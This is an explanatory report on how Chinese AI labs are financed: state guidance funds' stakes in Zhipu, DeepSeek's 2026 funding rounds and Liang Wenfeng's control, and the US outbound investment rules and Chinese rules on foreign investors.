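These funds raised very little private money themselves. In seven of the eight, almost all the money comes from the local government or companies linked to it. The Hangzhou fund, for instance, gets 99.98% of its money from the city's urban construction company. Only the Tianjin fund gets a large share, about a third, from other sources.

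The local funds also invested most of their money late. They supplied 200 million of the roughly 4 billion yuan that Zhipu had raised up to November 2024, then 3.6 billion of the 4.4 billion yuan in its last private round, which ran from December 2024 to May 2025. Meituan, Tencent, Alibaba's affiliate Ant and several venture funds had already invested by then. According to the prospectus, Meituan held 4.27% just before the listing, Ant 3.99% and Tencent 1.73%.

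Zhipu's total state backing depends on whether funds are classified by who put money into them or by who controls them. The venture firm Legend Capital manages a fund that owned 1.66% of Zhipu, but 98% of the fund's money came from China's national social security fund. A Hunan provincial agency controls the manager of another fund, which owned 2.04%, although many other investors put money into it. Counting these and two venture funds with large city-government investors would raise the total from 16% to about 21%.

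Even 21% would be less than the stake of Zhipu's founders and the employee shareholding vehicles, which act together and owned 33% before the listing and 30% after it. The local funds answer to governments in six cities that compete for technology companies, so the funds might not vote together. Even if they did, their 14.6% would be well below the third of the votes needed to block a major decision.

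Before Zhipu listed, its investors had more influence than their votes alone gave them. They approved its annual budget and could, among other rights, nominate directors and have their shares redeemed. They gave up the redemption right before Zhipu first applied to list in June 2025, but would have got it back if Zhipu had not listed within 12 months. Their other special rights ended when Zhipu listed. The prospectus describes these rights for the pre-listing investors as a group and mentions no extra ones for the state funds.

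### What the cities got in return

Chengdu's High-tech Zone invested 300 million yuan in Zhipu to create Sichuan province's first major AI model, according to a Caixin report carried in Global Neighbours' *China's Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds*. Zhuhai's 500 million yuan was for developing Zhipu's GLM models.

Zhipu may have made local commitments, judging by its list of subsidiaries, though the prospectus doesn't set out any. It has subsidiaries named after Tianjin, Hangzhou, Chengdu, Zhuhai and Shanghai, the only cities in the table besides Beijing. It set up the Tianjin subsidiary in October 2024 with registered capital of 950 million yuan, the same amount that the Tianjin fund invested that December. A Beijing subsidiary set up in September 2024 has registered capital of 300 million yuan, the amount that Daxing district's fund invested in December.

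Registered capital is the amount a company's owner commits to pay into it, so the matching amounts suggest that Zhipu agreed to put each investment into a local subsidiary. The evidence is circumstantial. Zhipu also has subsidiaries named after Nanjing, Shenzhen and Huangshi, cities with no fund in the table, and a subsidiary can exist mostly on paper. The investment contracts, or the number of staff and servers in each city, would be better evidence.

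In July 2025, two state-owned investors from Pudong, Shanghai, announced a 1 billion yuan investment in Zhipu, according to DealStreetAsia's *Zhipu AI raises $140m from Shanghai state funds ahead of IPO*. The prospectus shows only 500 million yuan from the Pudong fund, which Zhipu had received by the end of May. The other half may have gone into a local project, or the investors may never have paid it. Press reports of state investments therefore don't reliably show how much a lab received.

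A city can also gain prestige from a lab's listing. The Beijing Municipal Government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) presents Zhipu's listing as proof that the city leads the global race in large models. Officials who want that prestige have a reason to help a lab list quickly.

### What research finds about state investment

Beraja and colleagues did the largest study of government venture investment in Chinese AI. They combined two commercial databases of deals with company registration records, covering 1,863 government funds with total capital of $912 billion by mid-2023. About 73% of the money these funds invested went into other funds, so the researchers traced it through up to four layers to the companies that received it. AI companies accounted for 23% of the amount invested by government funds, compared with 21% for private venture funds.

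The study measured a company's productivity by the number of major AI software products it had made. Government funds chose less productive companies than private funds did, but the government-backed companies increased their output faster afterwards.

This could mean that government funds are good at spotting neglected companies, or that their money helps more. It could also be partly arithmetic, since going from two products to four doubles a company's output, while going from 20 to 25 raises it by only a quarter. The study didn't randomly assign money to companies, so it can't fully separate these explanations.

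Private investors often follow government funds into AI companies. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* covers 9,623 AI companies with funding. Of these, 4,115 had both government and private investors, and the government invested first in 71% of those cases. Private investment was much more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the company directly than when the money had come through another fund. Beraja and colleagues think private investors treat the government's choice as a sign that a company fits official policy.

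The order of the investments alone doesn't prove that one caused the other, because private investors might have backed the same companies anyway. Zhipu also doesn't fit the pattern well, since most of its local government money came after large private investors had put money in. It is also very unusual among the 1.4 million AI companies that the study identified from registration records, because nearly all of them must be far smaller than a frontier lab.

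Luong and colleagues drew on hundreds of Chinese-language policy documents, audits, interviews and press reports, and reached a less favorable view of guidance funds. By early 2020, China had 1,741 guidance funds with a combined target of 11 trillion yuan, but they had raised only 4.76 trillion, or 43% of the target. Much of that money never went into any project. Many funds had poor managers and tended to avoid the early-stage companies they were meant to support. A smaller group of disciplined funds did better, especially where officials tolerated some risk and left decisions to professionals.

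The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Luong and colleagues judged guidance funds against the funds' own goals, while Beraja and colleagues compared them with private funds. A government fund can invest later than it is supposed to and still back companies that private funds would turn down. Audits and press reports also tend to report failures, while Beraja and colleagues warn that their deal databases may overrepresent successful investments. The data in both studies end before the 2025 rules, so they can't show whether those rules have made funds less cautious.

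### Is state money patient?

Supporters of guidance funds say that state money lets a lab do long-term research without having to make a profit soon. The National AI fund, for example, has a 13-year life. Shanghai has a 10-billion-yuan fund with a 15-year life, financed entirely by the government, according to China Daily's *Shanghai fund to start selecting sub-funds soon* (2025). Managers of such funds can wait years for a return, but they may still choose to sell early.

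It is too early to tell whether the local state funds that invested in Zhipu are patient investors. They put in most of their money about a year or less before the listing, and Chinese law barred everyone who had invested before the listing from selling for 12 months, until January 2027. The Zhipu shares that came out of lock-up in July 2026 were therefore presumably bought in the listing itself, and their holders promised to keep most of them.

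Local funds could have a strong incentive to sell their Zhipu shares in January. A 1.88% stake that cost 500 million yuan (about $70 million) was worth over $1.2 billion at Zhipu's September 2026 valuation, ignoring any dilution since the listing. A district government that is short of money might want to take that profit. If most of the local funds keep their shares through 2027, there will be much stronger evidence that they are patient investors.

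State money didn't free Zhipu from having to raise more. Zhipu reported a net loss of about $325 million in the first half of 2025, on revenue of about $26 million. If all of that loss were cash, the 3.8 billion yuan from the eight local funds would last about ten months at that rate. A lab that spends this quickly has to appeal to new investors, even if its current ones are patient.

### Is it cautious, slow and politically directed?

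Critics of state money say that officials avoid risk, take too long and invest for political reasons. The first criticism fits Zhipu fairly well. The company was worth 700 million yuan before its first major round in 2021, and about 20 billion before the round in which most of the local funds invested. Those funds let others take the early risk and paid a much higher price for their shares.

State funds moved quickly once they had decided to invest. Funds from six cities put 3.6 billion yuan into Zhipu in about six months. Competition between cities may have helped, because a city that hesitates can lose a lab's subsidiary to another city. This competition makes it easier for a well-known lab to raise money, though the central government dislikes it.

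Politics clearly affects which industries get money, and probably where a lab opens offices, but that doesn't show that state investors decide what a model can do or whether a lab publishes its weights. Nothing in Zhipu's prospectus or the reports on its state investors shows one of them asking for a change to a model, though they might have done so privately. Their most visible demands concern local economic development.

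A state-owned company may have business reasons for investing. China Mobile, for example, sells cloud computing as well as phone service, so its stake in Moonshot could bring it a customer or a model to sell. In that respect it is more like Alibaba than a district government.

### Directing a lab without owning it

Regulation gives the Chinese government influence even over labs in which it owns no stake. Moonshot, for example, had to unwind its overseas holding company. Since August 2023, any company that offers generative AI to the public in China has had to stop its models from producing illegal content and, where necessary, retrain them. Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and be registered with the internet regulator. Zhipu had completed eight of these registrations by June 2025.

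The government can also intervene in a company's sale, which an ordinary shareholder with a 2% stake could not do. In January 2026 officials in Beijing were considering whether to intervene in Meta's planned purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese roots, according to eWeek's *Zhipu Leads China's 'AI Tigers' With Hong Kong IPO*. The article mentions no state stake in Manus.

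## DeepSeek: from hedge fund profits to outside investors

Liang Wenfeng paid for DeepSeek with High-Flyer's profits for its first three years, so it took no money from the state or any other outsider. In 2026 he raised more than 155 billion yuan ($23 billion) in two rounds, including about 20 billion yuan of his own money, and gave almost none of the investors a vote.

### How High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek

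High-Flyer is a quantitative fund, which uses computer models to choose its trades. Such funds usually charge clients a yearly fee on the money they manage and keep a share of any profit. Most accounts put High-Flyer's assets at around 70 billion yuan, though this figure is unconfirmed. That money belongs to the clients, so High-Flyer can spend only its fees and whatever it makes on its own investments.

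If High-Flyer charges the common rates of 1% of assets a year plus 20% of profits, a 20% return would generate 14 billion yuan before fees, of which the firm would earn 3.5 billion (0.7 billion in management fees and 2.8 billion from its share of profits). In an exceptional year with a 50% return, it would earn 7.7 billion.

Either amount would pay for a small research lab. DeepSeek began as High-Flyer's AI unit (陈, 2026, *DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊*), so it presumably had the use of High-Flyer's computers from the start. By most accounts, these included a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, which High-Flyer built for roughly 1 billion yuan before US export controls cut off the supply. These figures are also unconfirmed.

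But fees on that scale couldn't have covered DeepSeek's spending in 2026 for long. It spent 11 billion yuan on infrastructure in the first seven months, or about 1.6 billion a month. At that rate, High-Flyer's earnings from the 20% year would last just over two months, and those from the 50% year about five. DeepSeek spent some of the 11 billion after outside money arrived in June, and might have spent less without that money.

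DeepSeek's net loss for the same seven months was only 715 million yuan, according to 动察Beating's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026). The loss is much smaller than the spending, probably because accountants spread the cost of chips and buildings over the years a company uses them. The lab still needs the cash when it buys them.

In a 2023 interview with the Chinese business outlet Waves, Liang gave his reasons for avoiding venture capital. He said that venture funds eventually need to sell their shares and want products quickly, so a lab that puts research first has trouble getting money from them. In 2024 he said that DeepSeek had no short-term plans to raise money.

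陈 reports that many people in China's AI industry credit DeepSeek's breakthroughs to this freedom from investors. They may be right, but DeepSeek also had thousands of chips that most start-ups couldn't afford, and Moonshot has built strong models with money from outside investors.

### Why Liang changed course

DeepSeek's immediate reason for turning to outside investors seems to have been that other companies were hiring away its researchers. The technical report for V4, published in April 2026, marks 10 of its nearly 300 authors as having left. Wang Bingxuan, a main author of DeepSeek's first large model, went to Tencent. Guo Daya, a core researcher on R1, left in March and reportedly joined ByteDance.

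Ten departures out of nearly 300 is a low rate, but some of these people would be hard to replace. DeepSeek was also in a weak position to compete for them with rivals that could offer cash. It gave staff options to buy shares later at a fixed price, but nobody could tell employees what the options were worth because the company had never sold shares to an outsider.

DeepSeek's June round set a price for its shares. The company also set aside a new option pool equal to 5% of the company, worth about 17.5 billion yuan at that price. 动察Beating reports that Liang later told investors keeping the team stable was the one interest the company could not give up.

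DeepSeek could have priced the options with a much smaller round, and it needed the rest of the money mainly for computing. It plans a data center in Inner Mongolia that would draw about a gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and hold at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips. Huawei can reportedly supply only about 16,000 at first and has raised the price. DeepSeek is also designing its own chip for running models, according to 证券时报's *300577间接入股，DeepSeek最新估值曝光* (2026).

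DeepSeek doubled its fundraising target partway through the second round, according to a report by The Information relayed by 智东西. It did so because prices of advanced Nvidia chips kept rising and because it wanted reserves in case an AI bubble burst. Holding reserves makes sense for a lab that can't get all the chips it wants at any price.

*China's DeepSeek eyes US$70b valuation in new talks weeks after first round* (Jiang, 2026) cites a source who said the second round followed so quickly because the first had been limited to a few chosen backers and others still wanted to invest. This does not explain why DeepSeek wanted more money.

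### The June 2026 round

Liang chose the investors himself and approached most of them. According to anecdotes in 动察Beating, one investor paid a middleman 5 million yuan for an introduction, traveled to Hangzhou three times without meeting Liang, and then got the money back. A state-backed fund that wanted to invest 3 billion yuan received only a company email address.

The reported contributions add up to about 51 billion yuan:

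| Investor | Reported contribution (billion yuan) |
|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 |
| Tencent | 10 |
| CATL and related investors | 5 |
| NetEase, JD.com, IDG Capital and Monolith | 3 each |
| Loyal Valley Capital and Shixiang | 1.5 each |
| National AI fund | 1 |

The Information reported the terms, citing two people with knowledge of the deal, and Reuters relayed its report. Outside investors had to put their money into a limited partnership that Liang manages, according to The Business Times' *China’s DeepSeek closes over 50 billion yuan funding with unusual deal structure* (2026). They got no votes in DeepSeek and could not sell for five years. The one exception was the National AI fund, which invested directly, got votes and had no lock-up.

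The investors did get some ordinary rights. They receive financial information that DeepSeek doesn't publish, and they can invest in later rounds ahead of new investors. In return, Liang's team asked to check the identity of everyone behind each fund, to keep the shares from ending up with unknown owners.

People close to Liang told The Information that the lock-up was meant to screen out investors looking for a quick exit. It probably did, since shares in private companies like ByteDance and OpenAI are often resold, and the lock-up ruled out anyone who expected to sell within five years.

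Some investors put off by the terms also had other worries. According to Yicai's *DeepSeek真实估值浮出水面？* (2026), one investor in the negotiations considered DeepSeek's abilities among the best in the world but declined because the company hadn't shown enough about how it would make money or how shareholders could eventually sell their shares.

State-linked investors supplied somewhat more of the June round than the 2% The Information reported. 叶 (2026) traced the backers of the fund Monolith used in *DeepSeek估值超3200亿元 一纸公告揭开阵容豪华的间接投资人*. Five of them have state backing, including Zhongguancun Science City, which is also behind one of Zhipu's shareholders. The five hold 21% of the fund, or about 610 million yuan. Together with the National AI fund's contribution, this brings the state-linked share of the round to about 3%, and other funds may have similar backers.

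### Was DeepSeek worth 350 billion or 400 billion yuan?

Reports of DeepSeek's value after the June round differ by about 50 billion yuan. This is close to the amount it raised, which may not be a coincidence. Anhui Korrun's filing implies a value of 350.88 billion yuan, while Jiang's source said about 400 billion. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) cites Reuters for a range of $52 billion to $59 billion, the same two values in dollars.

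Korrun's filing implies that DeepSeek was worth about 350 billion yuan after the deal. Monolith's fund invested 2.9 billion yuan and ended up with 0.8265% of the company, and 2.9 billion divided by 0.008265 is 350.88 billion. 动察Beating presents 350 billion as the pre-money valuation, which would make the two figures agree, since adding 51 billion gives 401 billion. But if DeepSeek had been worth 402 billion after the deal, Monolith's 2.9 billion would have bought only 0.72%.

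The company registry supports the filing. The partnership for outside investors owned 8.52% of DeepSeek after the round, and Monolith's fund owned 9.70% of the partnership, which gave the fund an indirect stake of 0.826% in DeepSeek.

A filing by the supplement maker By-Health is consistent with a valuation of about 351 billion yuan. By-Health put 130 million yuan into the same fund. That was 4.48% of the fund, and 4.48% of the fund's 0.8265% stake is an indirect stake of 0.037%. The filing rounds this to 0.04%, which would imply a lower valuation of 325 billion.

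The 350.88 billion yuan valuation is post-money. The 400 billion figure probably comes from mistaking it for pre-money and adding the new investment a second time.

Public records, including the registry, also don't show how Liang put in his 20 billion yuan. The shares issued to new investors in June made up 8.8% of the company and were worth about 31 billion yuan, the amount the outside investors paid. Liang's stakes shrank by exactly as much as if he had bought no shares. He may have paid in his money before the registry change, or put it in without taking new shares.

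Jiang and Dina both link Liang's contribution to his staying in charge. The contribution can't have mattered much to his control, because 20 billion yuan would have bought less than 6% of DeepSeek at that price, and he and a holding partnership, Ningbo Cheng'en, already owned all of it.

### The second round

DeepSeek first sought at least 10 billion yuan in its second round, then raised the target to 50 billion, 80 billion and 100 billion. Talks paused before the round closed in October. Anonymous sources put the final total at 105.5 billion yuan, but some of the details can be checked against registry changes reported in November.

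The investors again used a limited partnership, this time Hangzhou Chengyan. It owns 17.265% of DeepSeek, according to 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. The partnership is managed by Hangzhou Chengce, which is 99% owned by Liang. Chengce's own share of the partnership is now 0.0001%, but as manager it still controls the decisions.

Tencent was one of the two largest contributors, with 9.5653% of Chengyan. Chengyan holds 17.265% of DeepSeek, so Tencent's stake in DeepSeek from this round is 1.65%, for which it reportedly paid 10 billion yuan. China Mobile has 7.6522% of Chengyan, which gives it 1.32% of DeepSeek, and at the same price it paid about 8 billion yuan.

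Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* names the five largest contributors. The table's amounts for China Mobile, Citic Securities and Monolith are estimates based on Tencent's reported 10 billion.

| Contributor | Share of Chengyan | Stake in DeepSeek from this round | Amount paid (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 9.57% | 1.65% | 10 |
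| Three CATL funds | 9.57% | 1.65% | 10 |
| China Mobile | 7.65% | 1.32% | 8 |
| Citic Securities entity | 7.65% | 1.32% | 8 |
| Monolith | 7.17% | 1.24% | 7.5 |

The estimate for Monolith matches the 7.5 billion yuan that The Information reported weeks before the registry changes became public, so its sources were evidently well informed. The same method supports The Information's claim that state-linked investors supplied 27% of the round. STAR Market Daily's *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (2026) lists Chengyan's partners, including China Mobile, China Telecom, Citic Securities and funds linked to China Life, the investment bank CICC and the chipmaker SMIC. Their contributions and 1 billion yuan from the National AI fund total about 28.7 billion yuan, or 27%.

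The registry is less consistent with the reported post-money valuation of 615.5 billion yuan. If 10 billion yuan bought a 1.65% stake, the company was worth about 605.5 billion, which matches the pre-money valuation plus the money raised. The 615.5 billion figure may contain a wrong digit.

Tencent now owns about 4% of DeepSeek. It held a little over 33% of the June partnership, according to 财联社's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地* (2026), which gave it about 2.8% of the company. The second round diluted that stake to about 2.35%, and Tencent acquired another 1.65% in that round. At the second-round price, its stake is worth about 24 billion yuan, 4 billion more than it paid.

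Many smaller investors have an even less direct stake, through funds they back. Monolith's second-round fund alone has 13 listed companies among its backers, including the video site Bilibili, the drinks chain Mixue and Zijin Mining.

### Did DeepSeek repeat the June terms?

郑 reports that the second-round investors have no votes either. People familiar with the deal told STAR Market Daily that some investors asked for better terms through their fund managers and were nearly always told the terms were not negotiable. At least one state investor stayed out because its own rules barred it from investing through such a structure. The large state contribution is more striking because China Mobile and the others accepted terms that the National AI fund had avoided.

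The National AI fund very probably bought its second-round shares directly, as it did in June, rather than through Chengyan, whose list of partners doesn't include it. DeepSeek's registered capital rose from 16.45 million to 19.92 million yuan in the round, so the new shares make up 17.43% of the company. Chengyan has 17.265%, which leaves about 0.16% for another investor. At the second-round price, that stake costs about 1 billion yuan, the amount the fund reportedly invested.

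The five-year lock-up may not apply to the new investors. 动察Beating expects that they will be able to sell in 2029 at the earliest if DeepSeek applies to list by the end of 2026, whereas the June investors must wait until 2031. Chinese listing rules require investors who buy in shortly before an application to hold their shares for three years, so the 2029 date suggests that DeepSeek did not impose a longer lock-up on the new investors. But the same article says that most outside investors accepted five years, without distinguishing between the rounds, and no contract is public.

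### How much control Liang has

Liang had complete control before June and has kept almost all of it. The table's figures for before and after June come from 叶. Except for Chengyan's, the figures in the last column are estimates made by applying the second round's dilution to the earlier stakes.

| Shareholder | Before June | After the June round | After the second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en | 66% | 60.19% | 49.7% |
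| Liang directly | 34% | 31.01% | 25.6% |
| June investors' partnership | None | 8.52% | 7.0% |
| Chengyan | None | None | 17.3% |
| National AI fund | None | 0.28% | 0.4% |

Liang and Ningbo Cheng'en together hold 75.3%. 动察Beating puts Liang's stake at more than 75%, so it evidently counts Cheng'en's shares as his. If he controls Cheng'en and each share carries one vote, he casts 99.6% of the votes. 舒书's *DeepSeek的悖论* (2026) gives a figure of 100%, which excludes the National AI fund.

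The partnerships make less difference to Liang's control than press coverage suggests. Even if every outside investor had votes and they all voted together, they would have just under 25%, short of the third needed to block a major decision, and Liang would still win every vote.

The arrangement will matter more if DeepSeek keeps selling shares. Another round as large as the second would cut Liang's 75.3% to about 62%, below the two-thirds needed to change the company's articles of association. With the two partnerships' votes, he would still have 82% of the vote. The arrangement also keeps dozens of investors out of shareholder meetings.

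He has told investors how he intends to use this control. According to one of Jiang's sources, he said repeatedly at an online meeting in May 2026 that DeepSeek was pursuing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human abilities. He added that DeepSeek would do anything that made its models more intelligent and had no interest in anything else. Investors who joined after the meeting can't easily complain that he puts research before profit.

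### What investors without votes can influence

An investor with 1.65% of a company and no votes can't block its decisions, and a lock-up keeps it from threatening to sell. Threatening to withhold more money would also give it little influence for now, because the two rounds would pay for about eight years of infrastructure at the spending rate of early 2026. The new data center will shorten that considerably, but DeepSeek is unlikely to need another 10 billion from Tencent soon.

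Tencent and China Mobile have more to offer as business partners. DeepSeek looked for investors whose businesses fit with its own, and some of the internet companies in the second round plan to work with it, according to STAR Market Daily. For example, if Tencent put a DeepSeek model into one of its big apps, it would be a customer and could ask for changes to the model. Tencent's investment may help it get such a deal.

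Tencent can also affect DeepSeek by hiring its staff, as it did with Wang Bingxuan. Liang has said a stable team is the one thing he can't compromise on, so a promise to stop recruiting from DeepSeek might matter more to him than another investment. None of the reports on the two rounds mentions such a promise.

The partnership agreements could contain rights that outsiders don't know about. For example, limited partners can sometimes remove a manager for serious misconduct. If the investors in Chengyan can remove Chengce, they have some protection against Liang misusing their money. They still couldn't outvote him on DeepSeek's research or releases, because the partnership holds only 17.3% of the shares.

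### What the National AI fund's votes could do

The National AI fund's stake is too small to decide a vote, but the fund benefits in other ways from holding its shares directly. Under Chinese company law, a shareholder in a private company like DeepSeek can read the minutes of shareholder and board meetings and ask to inspect the accounts. Investors in the partnerships are not DeepSeek shareholders, so they have only the information rights in their contracts. The fund can also sell when other investors can't, and a sale by a central-government fund could alarm them.

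A small state stake can carry real power if it comes with special rights. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary and got one of its three board seats. DeepSeek's deal could include similar rights. 舒书 describes the fund's votes as a channel for decisions about computing, without citing a source. The Information's account mentions neither a board seat nor a restriction of the votes to computing. If the votes are ordinary ones, the fund probably wanted them more to avoid handing public money to a partnership that Liang runs than to influence decisions.

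## Foreign investors and the rules closing them out

DeepSeek raised its money inside China, but in their early years Moonshot and MiniMax relied on funds that raise dollars abroad and invest them in Chinese start-ups. The US has restricted this kind of investment since January 2025 and plans to ban most of what remains. In 2026 the Chinese government also tightened its control over AI companies with parents or buyers abroad.

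### Dollar funds and Gulf investors

A dollar fund raises US dollars from backers such as university endowments and pension funds, and pays them back in dollars. HongShan, which manages some of the best-known dollar funds in China, was the Chinese arm of the Silicon Valley firm Sequoia Capital until the two split. By most accounts, HongShan invested early in Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu. Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco, reportedly invested in Zhipu in 2024. The sizes of these stakes are unconfirmed.

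Many Chinese investment firms run both dollar and yuan funds, so a firm's name doesn't show where its money comes from. IDG Capital, which runs both, put 3 billion yuan into DeepSeek in June 2026 through a Chinese partnership, so it probably used yuan. MiniMax, by contrast, priced its private shares in dollars from 2021 to 2025, as companies with an offshore parent usually do.

### The offshore holding structure

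Foreign funds rarely buy shares in a Chinese start-up directly. Chinese law limits foreign ownership of some internet businesses, and foreign investors prefer contracts under a legal system they know. An offshore holding structure deals with both problems by putting a company registered abroad on top of the Chinese business. Founders usually build it in four steps:

1. They register a parent company, often in the Cayman Islands. Investors buy shares in this company, and their vetoes and redemption rights apply to it.
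2. The parent sets up a subsidiary in Hong Kong, which can lower the tax on dividends.
3. The Hong Kong company sets up a subsidiary in mainland China. It counts as foreign-owned, and it can bring in the investors' dollars and change them into yuan.
4. The founders personally own another mainland company, which holds any licenses that foreigners can't. This company signs contracts that give the foreign-owned subsidiary its profits and control over its decisions.

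An investor can later sell its Cayman shares to another foreigner without any share in a mainland company changing hands. The contracts in the last step are the weak point. If the founders break them, the investors may have to ask a Chinese court to enforce an arrangement meant to get around a Chinese ownership limit.

MiniMax listed in Hong Kong through a Cayman company. Zhipu, a mainland company, listed its own shares in Hong Kong, so foreigners can invest in a Chinese lab that has no offshore parent once it is public.

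### How the US rules tightened

In an August 2023 executive order, President Joe Biden directed the US Treasury to restrict American investment in Chinese chips, quantum technology and AI. The resulting rule took effect on 2 January 2025. It bans some private deals and requires investors to notify Treasury of others, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026). Treasury doesn't approve deals one by one, so investors must decide for themselves which category a deal falls into. If they get it wrong, Treasury can cancel the deal or make them sell the investment.

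For AI, the category depends partly on how much computing a company used to train a model. Investors must notify Treasury if training took more than 10²³ operations, and they can't invest at all if it took more than 10²⁵, LexBlog reports. Some smaller systems also require notification because of their purpose, which the law firm Pillsbury says can include cybersecurity or controlling robots.

The 10²⁵ threshold was high enough to allow American investment in a frontier lab. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters a model uses for each token (a word or part of one), times the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gives 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. If V3 was DeepSeek's largest training run and no other part of the ban applied,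 an American fund could have bought shares in early 2025 by notifying Treasury, if Liang had been selling any.

Newer models may be over the threshold. A model that uses 60 billion parameters per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens takes about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, though it presumably uses only a small fraction of them for each token.

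The US Treasury received about 100 notifications in the first 21 months of its outbound investment program, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). The notifications cover chips as well as AI, so the number of reported deals with frontier labs must be smaller and could be zero.

In December 2025 Congress passed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, which gave the program a basis in law for seven years and required Treasury to write new rules. Treasury published its draft on 22 October 2026. The draft would ban private investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, which it calls a "super intelligence system". Investors could no longer simply report such a deal, according to Treasury's fact sheet as described in *US Treasury moves to curb AI, chip and biotech deals in China* (Stan, 2026).

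Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) explains that Treasury dropped the computing thresholds because AI is changing too fast for one number to identify the advanced models. The table compares the rule in force with the draft for a Chinese lab that has no military or other sensitive purpose and is not on any US government list.

| American investment | Rule in force | October 2026 draft |
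|---|---|---|
| Private shares, largest model under 10²³ operations | Allowed | Ban |
| Private shares, largest model between 10²³ and 10²⁵ | Allowed with notification | Ban |
| Private shares, largest model over 10²⁵ | Ban | Ban |
| Listed shares with ordinary shareholder rights | Allowed | Allowed |
| Up to $2 million as a limited partner in a foreign fund | Allowed | Allowed |

The ban would also cover small private deals. Wiseman and Tang (2026) report in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* that the draft applies only to investments above $50,000. But according to Inside BCI's *US Treasury proposes barring new US private investment in Chinese brain-computer interface* (2026), that minimum covers only deals that investors have to report. The draft bans the AI deals outright, so an American couldn't buy even $10,000 of Moonshot's private shares.

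The rules apply to Americans wherever they work, but not to foreign funds as such. HongShan could still invest in a lab, but an American partner at the firm couldn't approve the deal. An American endowment could commit more than $2 million to a HongShan fund only if the fund made a binding promise not to use the endowment's money for banned deals. Funds that want to keep their American backers will probably make that promise and pay for any shares in AI labs with other investors' money. Gulf investors such as Prosperity7 face no such limit, though Rhodium Group expects Washington to press other governments to adopt similar rules.

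The draft would not force anyone to sell existing shares. According to *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), it isn't retroactive, and the current rule applies until Treasury finishes the new one, which the law requires by 13 March 2027. Funds could also keep investing money their American backers had already committed under binding contracts.

### What the Entity List does to Zhipu

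In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, so companies need a license to supply it with American goods, software or technology, including some products made abroad with American technology. The list itself doesn't stop anyone from buying Zhipu's shares, lending it money or paying to use its models.

Under the outbound investment rules, a private deal that an American would otherwise only have to report is illegal if the company is on the Entity List. This provision has applied since the rules took effect on 2 January 2025, so American funds had about two weeks before Zhipu was added to the list in which they might have bought its private shares by notifying Treasury. Treasury's draft expansion of the rules would add a Pentagon list of companies linked to the Chinese military, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment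 Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026).

Zhipu could still raise money without American investors, since local governments supplied most of its last private round. After it listed on the Hong Kong exchange in January 2026, Americans could buy its shares there.

### Beijing's limits on foreign buyers and parents

Manus, a start-up founded by Chinese entrepreneurs, moved its legal home to Singapore, and Meta later agreed to buy it for $2 billion. In April 2026 China's state planning agency ordered Meta to undo the purchase, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The government also investigated whether Manus and other AI start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control laws. Investors in a Chinese lab with an offshore parent now have to consider that Beijing may block a sale even if the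 buyer, seller and shares are all outside China.

Manus also exposed a gap in the American rules. Treasury had trouble justifying a review of US venture firm Benchmark's investment in Manus, because Manus was by then in Singapore. Rhodium Group thinks Treasury wrote part of the draft to avoid the same problem. That part would cover a company registered anywhere if its main business activities are in China, or if a Chinese person or company can direct its management through shares or a contract.

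In early June the Chinese government issued broader rules on overseas deals. China Money Network reports that the rules let officials review overseas investments and transfers for national security risks, and bar companies from passing restricted technology abroad through training or staff exchanges. Christopher Beddor of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics says the rules are aimed mainly at Chinese companies and investors. They cover what leaves China, so they don't directly stop a foreign fund from investing in a lab.

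Chinese officials have raised the possibility of restricting who may fund domestic AI start-ups, according to one anonymous source. They did so around June 2026 at meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, which were mostly about limiting overseas access to Chinese models. The officials had not settled the scope of the measures. It is unconfirmed whether a lab already needs official approval before it takes American money.

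### How Moonshot moved its legal home to China

Moonshot replaced its offshore holding structure before it applied to list in Hong Kong. The Information connects the change to new action by Chinese regulators, but the specific rule is unconfirmed.

Regulators probably changed their position between January 2026, when MiniMax went public through a Cayman company, and early September, by which time Moonshot had filed. The Manus order and the June rules both date from this period. The June rules are a plausible cause, because a foreign buyer could take over a lab with a Cayman parent without a sale inside China. But the cause could also be unpublished guidance from the securities regulator, which has required Chinese companies to register their overseas listings with it since 2023.

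Moonshot hasn't published the details of its move, but a hypothetical lab can illustrate how such a move usually works. The lab's Cayman parent is worth $1 billion. The founder owns 60% of the parent, a Chinese internet company owns 15%, and a dollar fund owns 25%.

The founder and the internet company first take shares in the lab's mainland company, in proportion to their offshore stakes. The internet company can hold its shares through a mainland subsidiary. If Chinese law allows foreign ownership of the lab's business, the dollar fund can also exchange its Cayman shares for mainland ones. Otherwise someone, usually the lab or new investors with yuan, has to buy the fund out for $250 million.

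If the dollar fund paid $50 million, its profit is $200 million. China generally taxes a foreign seller's profit at 10%, so the fund would owe $20 million. China's foreign exchange authorities may also need to clear the payment to the fund, which gives the government another way to influence the timing. Once everyone has moved or been paid, the lab ends the contracts between its mainland companies, gives employees new stock options and closes the Cayman parent.

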